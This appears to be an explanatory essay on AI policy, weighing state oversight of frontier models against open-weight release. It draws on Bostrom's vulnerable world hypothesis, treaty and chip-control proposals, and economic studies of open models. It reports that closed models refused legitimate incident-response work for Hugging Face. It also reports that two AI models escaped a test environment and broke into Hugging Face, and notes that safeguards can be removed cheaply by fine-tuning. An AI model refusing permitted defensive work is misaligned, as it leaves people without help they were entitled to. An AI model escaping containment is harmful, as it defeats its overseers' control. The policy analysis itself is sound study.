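# National Security Oversight and Open Innovation in AI Safety Policy

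## Open and closed AI models, and two meanings of surveillance

Policymakers working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide who may obtain, inspect and change the most capable AI models. Some researchers and officials want governments to see and test those models early, and to have the power to stop a dangerous one. Others think safety and progress both depend on models that anybody can download and examine in detail. Most of the disagreement concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models also write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

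### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, computers process trillions of words of text and adjust the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next piece of text slightly better. Later rounds of training turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Programmers don't write the weights themselves, and even the developers only partly understand what any group of them does. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, whereas training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts.

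Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A clinic can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can adapt one that handles their language badly. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this result along with several similar ones.

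Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it in January 2025 to pass some of its R1 model's reasoning skill to much smaller models. Keeping a model's weights private only partly protects its abilities, because a rival that collects enough of its answers can try to distill it without the weights.

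### From closed to open source

Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Its weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its partners run, and people use it through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common scale as of 3 December 2026, and Fable 5.2 ranked first with 368 points.

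The best open-weight model on that scale, with 337 points, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay private. Moonshot first offered the model only through its own interface, on 23 October, and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore a closed model for twelve days before Moonshot released the weights. Not everyone who can download the weights can run them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory.

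An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with much more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a full description is enough. A current example is Marin "Snowball", a much smaller model that the research lab Open Athena announced on 29 October 2026. Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public, and estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight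 models of similar size.

Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe the definition requires. Some releases fall in between. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data but not all of it. Politicians and companies often call all of these "open source", which obscures a difference that matters for policy. A person needs only the weights to run, alter or misuse a model, but needs the data, the code and snapshots from the course of training to learn how it came to behave as it does. Researchers often have none of this additional material, as Ai2, an American non-profit, pointed out in November 2026 when it released a family of small models that included it. Releasing only the weights therefore creates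 most of the danger of openness but leaves out a good part of the promised transparency.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka counted 93 days between an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, reaching a score and the open-weight Kimi matching it. Mozilla put the gap at a little over four months. Willison reported that on another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5.1 and behind only one closed model. All these figures compare publicly available models, and companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

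### What a developer gives up with the weights

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, monitor how people use the model, and withdraw it. Anthropic did all three with Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current model, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the safeguards against hacking were strict enough that many users complained. The company monitored use and required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could detect attacks and shut them down. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every customer.

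Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, could take the file down, and that would stop many casual users, but copies on other people's machines would keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds of control that the developer loses. The developer can no longer decide who gets access, see what users do, or trace misuse back to its source. It cannot make users install a repair, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once. It also cannot ensure that the model's text and images are labelled as machine-made. A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own leading models, helped write the framework, so this account is unlikely to be an opponent's exaggeration.

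A developer's control over a closed model is also incomplete. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently block every "jailbreak", a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. A developer would also lose its controls, without choosing to, if thieves copied the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no public case of this had been confirmed as of December 2025. Control can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong, such as those who lost Fable 5 overnight. Nobody could have cut off access in this way for a company running an open-weight model on its own computers.

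### Watching AI, and using AI to watch people

The word "surveillance" is confusing in this debate because people use it to mean both the state monitoring AI and the state using AI to monitor people.

When a state monitors AI development and use, it aims to prevent harm. Its officials might test a model before release, require companies to report very large training runs, or make firms that rent out computing power check their customers' identities. They monitor developers, data centres and buyers of computing power. When they can also require changes or stop a project, the arrangement amounts to government oversight of AI.

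A state can use AI to watch its own population or someone else's. Governments could already collect far more messages, recordings and camera footage than their staff could go through. A language model can read all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systems which help governments analyse vast streams of data could also enable social control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over uses of AI that included domestic surveillance.

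In practice, the two activities overlap because monitoring how people use AI eventually means monitoring the people, through the same records. The customer data that Anthropic keeps to catch attackers also contain everyone else's requests, so a government that obtained the data to find hackers could search them for dissidents. A model that runs on someone's own computer sends no such record to its developer, which protects journalists and terrorists equally. But the developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a security agency that wants to monitor citizens, and open release removes that protection because the agency can download the model and use it without the developer's permission.

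### Safety and national security

In AI policy, safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Harm to people in any country matters equally for safety, while national security is the defence of one state against its rivals and attackers. A model that helps criminals shut down a power grid is bad for both, and the two often require the same measures.

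In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was a safety failure, with no hostile state behind it. To investigate, Hugging Face's staff first turned to Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same way as launching one. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, the staff made progress only with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which also let them keep sensitive data on their own machines.

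The refusals made sense for safety, since the models could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, but they delayed the victim's response. Hugging Face is a company, but government network defenders could run into the same refusals, and they would have an extra reason to hesitate over the remedy because it came from China. The episode does not prove that defenders need open weights, since a developer could relax its safeguards for people it has vetted.

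Official titles do not follow the distinction neatly. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent a parliamentary committee a list of security risks that ranged from chemical and biological weapons to child sexual abuse and fraud, which is a crime but hardly an attack on the state (Kyle, 2025). eWeek reported that bias and freedom of speech were outside the institute's focus. Loss of control remained within it, and a ministerial statement of 24 February 2025 still warned of risks from "the models themselves" and promised to test models "open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

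### How security came to the front

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to spread disinformation. It then published larger versions in stages until November so that outsiders could study each one.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. A 2024 study commissioned under the order concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

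Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025. On 3 June the US Commerce Department announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new body would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Although these are national security concerns, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported.

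In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed open weights, partly because American open models would have strategic value if they became the world's standard. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models openly, and directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models, the most capable of their time, for national security risks.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. In early June Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold. The directive that took Fable 5 offline followed ten days later. RUSI calls the trend "securitisation", in which officials recast an issue as an existential threat and a small group then decides it outside ordinary politics.

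## The argument that long-term safety needs state oversight

The best-known case for giving governments much more power over dangerous technology comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is only incidentally about AI. It compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy. People can't put balls back, so if the urn contains a black one, they will eventually draw it if research continues.

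### Easy nuclear weapons

Bostrom classes nuclear weapons as a "grey ball", a technology that does harm without destroying civilization, because they are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. They couldn't have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had shut down physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. After the first few cities were destroyed, the state might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and paid informants. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, since law and order might have collapsed instead.

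The vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this argument. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition" that Bostrom says it is in now. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

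Easy nuclear weapons would be what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would want to cause it, could do so. A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful states a strong incentive to do something devastating. The Cold War might have been an example if a surprise attack could have destroyed all of the enemy's missiles and submarines. A Type-2b vulnerability arises when huge numbers of people each benefit from doing a little damage that adds up to devastation, as could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Type-0 covers accidents, in which everyone wrongly agrees that a new technology is worth the risk. Bostrom mentions AI mostly in passing, but in a note he classes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, as Type-2a.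 The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. He thinks halting invention altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against a Type-1 threat. Halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since for some technologies one such person would be enough. The remaining options are extremely effective preventive policing, to stop individuals, and strong global governance, to stop states.

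To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI checks for suspicious activity and alerts a human "freedom officer" if it finds any. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output, which is still more than a trillion dollars. Bostrom does not estimate what the tags would really cost.

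Bostrom doesn't recommend building the surveillance system either. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that surveillance this thorough could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. Better policing inside each country would also do little about Type-2a threats and might make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own people. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, complained that critics often misread Bostrom's position on surveillance.

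Bostrom's point about timing is harder to dismiss. A black ball might be used within days of its discovery, which is too soon for anyone to build a reliable surveillance system. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who later came to power could switch it on. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, but he leaves open whether they would work in practice. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain biology labs and know-your-customer rules for the labs' suppliers.

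### From the urn to AI

People who apply this reasoning to AI need five premises:

1. Some AI capability will let an individual or a small group cause mass harm.
2. Many people will hold that capability.
3. At least a few of them will use it.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to contain the damage.
5. Only states can prevent this.

If all five are true, long-term safety depends on governments that can find out who has such AI and stop them from using it.

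Much of the argument's force comes from the number of holders. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that somebody does so approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose that N people hold a dangerous capability, and that each has the same small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that a particular holder causes none is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

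1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder of a dangerous AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten holders create a yearly risk of about 0.001%, and a million holders create a risk of about 63%. Over ten years, those risks rise to about 0.01% and more than 99.99%. For a million holders to be as safe as ten, each would have to be 100,000 times less likely to cause a catastrophe. Better screening or deterrence is unlikely to achieve that, so supporters of oversight try to limit the number of holders.

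The formula is correct only if the holders act independently. Real attackers copy each other, and one event can provoke many of them at once. For a given average p, this clusters the catastrophes, so a year without any is more likely than the formula indicates, and a bad year is worse. Giving everyone the same p is also a simplification. A million hospital technicians pose less risk than a million cult members, and extra holders add no danger if their p is zero. The value of p depends on whether people have the necessary skill and whether anybody stops them, as well as on their intentions. If defences foil nine attempts in ten, the yearly risk from a million holders drops from 63% to about 10%.

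Bostrom and two co-authors have applied similar reasoning to people with good intentions, under the name "unilateralist's curse". It fits open release well, because one release is enough to make a dangerous model public. If twenty companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it can safely publish the weights, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 64%.

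### Secrecy, a halt or a lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as states have done with the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and the chips could report which country they were in. Developers would secure their model weights against terrorist groups and rogue employees. They think securing the weights against a superpower would take years and would drive away the Chinese researchers who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.

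Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, though virologists who proved their identity could still use such a model through its developer. They don't object to openness in general, and say that technology that favours defence should spread widely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are unlikely to stop developing AI. Militaries want the abilities that a moratorium would target, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. The paper also opposes the United States racing ahead alone. A state that got superintelligence first could dominate all the others, so the paper expects its rivals to sabotage the project before then, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres with missiles as a last resort. It calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",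 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement to prevent this. They think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, and that the halt might need to last decades.

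Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and university labs as well as large companies. People could keep using existing models.

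The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They support the ban because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, eventually on a home computer. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

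According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is the basis for this argument, argue much more fully that superintelligence would be disastrous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that it has to come now. Scher and colleagues address both points about the treaty. They say that delay would let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities, and that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. By Raschka's figure, the Chinese model Kimi took 93 days to match Fable 5.1, which suggests that such a pause would now gain even less time. But Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign a treaty.

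Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a way to make them stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country without such AI, or three years behind, might go to war like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and that an autocracy could also use the technology to repress its own people permanently. Amodei therefore wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and the machines that make them, and to deny both to adversaries.

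At home, Amodei would let the government block the release of models that fail tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would also restrict the government. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of the January essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. In June, he proposed banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stopping agencies from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis.

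Yao Xu and Guo Borui, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, point out in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that these proposals would suit Anthropic well. They say mandatory testing would be a small burden for Anthropic, which already tests its models heavily, but a heavier one for start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also ask why a ban on autonomous weapons should stop at the American border if the aim is to protect humanity. Fudan isn't neutral either, since China is the main country to which Amodei wants to deny chips. A commercial motive doesn't make Amodei wrong about authoritarian rivals. A more direct objection is that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own citizens, which doesn't by itself show that the government will attack anyone else.

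The three plans conflict when applied to a specific decision. Suppose an American company with excellent security plans a training run of 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues would forbid it. Amodei would want the company to finish before any Chinese rival and test the model before release. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably allow the run too, provided it didn't look like a bid for superintelligence and the company kept the weights secret if they proved dangerous. But they expect a large American lead to provoke sabotage, whereas Amodei thinks it would protect democracies. All of them want governments to keep track of chips and developers, but they disagree about what governments should do with the information.

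### How well the premises hold up

Whether AI will let small groups cause mass harm is partly a question about technology in general. The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's idea in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (November 2018), a year before Bostrom's final paper came out. He was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warned against relying too much on governance to deal with extreme scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. This example also supports Hanson, because the cult had a chemical weapon and wanted mass death but did not achieve it.

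The disagreement is about whether AI would have supplied what the cult lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some models without safeguards already outperform experts on several virology tests. But answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one, so experiments with novices in laboratories are better evidence of whether AI would help.

Many people may eventually have such a capability, but this isn't inevitable. Open release would give it to them at once. Without open release, cheaper training would spread it more slowly, if the trend that worries Scher and colleagues continues. Secrecy therefore delays the spread, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. They want governments to use that time to repair infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

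The weakest number in the argument is p. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Critics reply that very few people want a global catastrophe, and that fewer still have the patience and skill to cause one, even with help. If the true figure were one in a billion per year, a million people with access would create a yearly risk of 0.1% instead of 63%. Nobody has measured p to within a factor of a thousand, so the formula shows how fast the danger grows with access but not how large it is.

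Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that attackers have the advantage in some fields. A new virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and many power and water systems run old software that operators can't easily take offline to repair. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, withstands attacks much better, so defenders may be able to keep up on laptops even if they can't in power stations. Scher and colleagues respond that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a period when they can use new tools before the repairs are made. For software, that is a reason to delay access until defenders have caught up, but it doesn't justify permanent control, whereas for biology the period might never end.

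Companies can act cautiously without being compelled, so the claim that only states can prevent disaster is too strong as stated. Anthropic, for example, withheld Claude Mythos Preview though no law required it to. But a cautious company can't bind a careless competitor, and a single careless company is enough to cause disaster, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Only a state, or several acting together, can compel a company that refuses to take precautions.

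States can also cause catastrophes, however, and somebody has to decide which risks justify which powers. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars has been making that judgement for everyone else. They saw little evidence that more draconian policies against extinction risks are necessary or effective. Bostrom's defenders answered that he had proposed a hypothesis without claiming it was true, and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but it doesn't justify citing his paper as a reason to build a surveillance system now.

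Economist Bryan Caplan's essay "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan observed that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended or softened mainly because their founders died and less committed successors took over, or because freer countries defeated them or showed their citizens a better life. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries outside it, and new technology might help it find loyal successors. Caplan guessed a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

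If Caplan is right, lasting tyranny is one of the long-term catastrophes that oversight should prevent, and supporters of oversight have to count it just as they count a pandemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surveillance system cut the chance of a devastating attack this century from 3% to 1% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 4%. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject the system.

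Bostrom answers that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom than the agreement they propose, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison works only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which they otherwise think unlikely. Amodei doesn't fully trust governments or companies with AI this powerful and wants each to check the other.

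The AI plans call for governments to monitor chips, data centres and a limited number of specialists, and none proposes anything like a freedom tag. Hendrycks and colleagues would add identity checks for people who want access to hazardous abilities. Most people could go unmonitored as long as building dangerous AI required expensive hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers at all and consider it morally undesirable to try.

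## The argument that safety needs openness

Many people who oppose strict state control of AI think such control would make the world more dangerous. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is the main current statement of their case. It appeared just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the forerunner of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

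The signatories make five claims, sometimes in the same paragraph: that open models make AI cheaper and speed up innovation, that customers who run them control their own data and tools, that outsiders can examine them and find flaws, that defenders need them to keep up with attackers, and that they stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and the first two are mostly about economics.

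*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that 235 organisations had signed it by early August. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers for running open models. A good free model gives people a reason to buy all of these. Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, at first abstained but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

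The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because closed models can also leak or fail, possibly without outsiders noticing. The letter contains no data to support these claims.

Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses, but he disputed the claims about safeguards and defence. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those accusing it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies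 from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

### What open models save

When anyone can host a model, hosting companies have to compete on price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured the effect with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. In the summer of 2025, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and open models cost $0.23, 87% less. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

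Even so, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people more willing than most to use open models, so the closed share elsewhere was probably higher.

For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a standard test. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at about a tenth of the price. If every customer had switched whenever such an alternative existed, spending would have fallen by about 70%. Scaling up from OpenRouter, which carries roughly 1% of the market, puts the savings at $24.8 billion for 2025.

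They also calculated what users of open models would have paid for equivalent closed ones, and got between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This range is a better estimate of what open models actually saved people in 2025 than the $24.8 billion, which is what they might have saved.

The larger number may overstate the benefit of open models. Customers may have stayed with closed models because they trusted the supplier or wanted to avoid the trouble of switching, in which case the number partly reflects how much they valued that trust or convenience. They could also have made some of the saving by switching to cheaper closed models. But the study leaves out the value of fine-tuning and of what researchers learn from open models, which could be larger than the direct savings. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

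The market has since changed. In June 2026, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found that open models handled 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Their price advantage had become less uniform. In July, Tunguz estimated that the typical leading open model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest cost about 90% less. Axios described Kimi K3 as approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from October, found no clear economic advantage after accounting for the model's token use and speed. Some American companies did save money by moving work to Chinese models.

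Developers bear much of the cost of opening their models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate what they gain and lose by doing so. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs at the time, so developers must be counting mostly on later gains. A company that stops expecting those gains has little reason to keep publishing weights.

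### Control over data and tools

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep its data there and avoid the risk of the model being withdrawn overnight, as Fable 5 was. Brookings adds that a local model keeps working when the network fails and avoids a delay of perhaps tens of milliseconds, which matters for a car or a search-and-rescue drone. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay closed, leaving users unable to inspect, adapt or control the services they use.

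Few customers can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, though. Most would rent it from a hosting company, which could see their data and cut them off. But they could switch to another host with the same model, which is an advantage over depending on one developer. A country can also keep running a foreign model's weights indefinitely, but it depends on the developer for the next version.

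Some customers don't want this much control. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a downloaded model offers little to customers who need a supplier they can hold accountable. Control over a downloaded model also lets criminals remove its safeguards, even though it protects users such as hospitals from losing access.

### How far a model resembles open-source software

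The signatories begin their letter with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors' software now supports most of the internet. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had made the same comparison three years earlier. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a proposal to license the most advanced models. The proposal called copying models "proliferation", a word people associate with nuclear weapons. Howard answered that models are just software, and that people who copy software call it installing or sharing.

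Howard also invoked the computer security principle that keeping a system's workings secret is a poor way to protect it. If more people can examine a model, they should find more of its flaws. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic justified building frontier models by arguing that nobody can study the risks properly without access to the best models. Howard thought the same reasoning applied to everyone else.

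The comparison works well for economics, since anyone can copy, adapt and build on either kind of product. It also works for some research. A scientist who has the weights can observe the calculations inside a model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a closed model might have changed or withdrawn it by then.

Openness helps less with finding flaws in AI models than in ordinary software. Programmers write source code so that other programmers can follow it, and a careful reader can sometimes find the line that causes a problem. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. Researchers often have to look for flaws by prompting the model and observing what it does, which they can also do with a closed model. Weights published without the training data and code are closer to a finished program whose source code the company has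 kept private, though they are much easier to modify.

Getting repairs installed is a bigger problem. When volunteers fix a security hole in Linux, the owners of the affected machines have a reason to install the repair, because the hole endangers them. Many never do, so old holes survive in open-source software too. But if a model's flaw is that it will help people make weapons, the person who would have to install the safer version is the one who wants the dangerous version. Outside scrutiny therefore helps most with flaws that hurt the user, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and least when the user is the threat. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that openness can make people less safe, however good a developer's intentions, if nobody can detect misuse and respond to it.

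Howard concluded from the software comparison that governments should regulate the use of models but not their development. They could punish misuse, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure chemical labs. In his view, developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That is harder to believe now than in 2023, because two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

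### Whether defenders gain more

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Amodei answers a stronger claim, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories don't quite claim this, but the case for release depends on something close to it. If a release helps attackers more than defenders, defenders would be better off without it, unless attackers would get an equally good model anyway.

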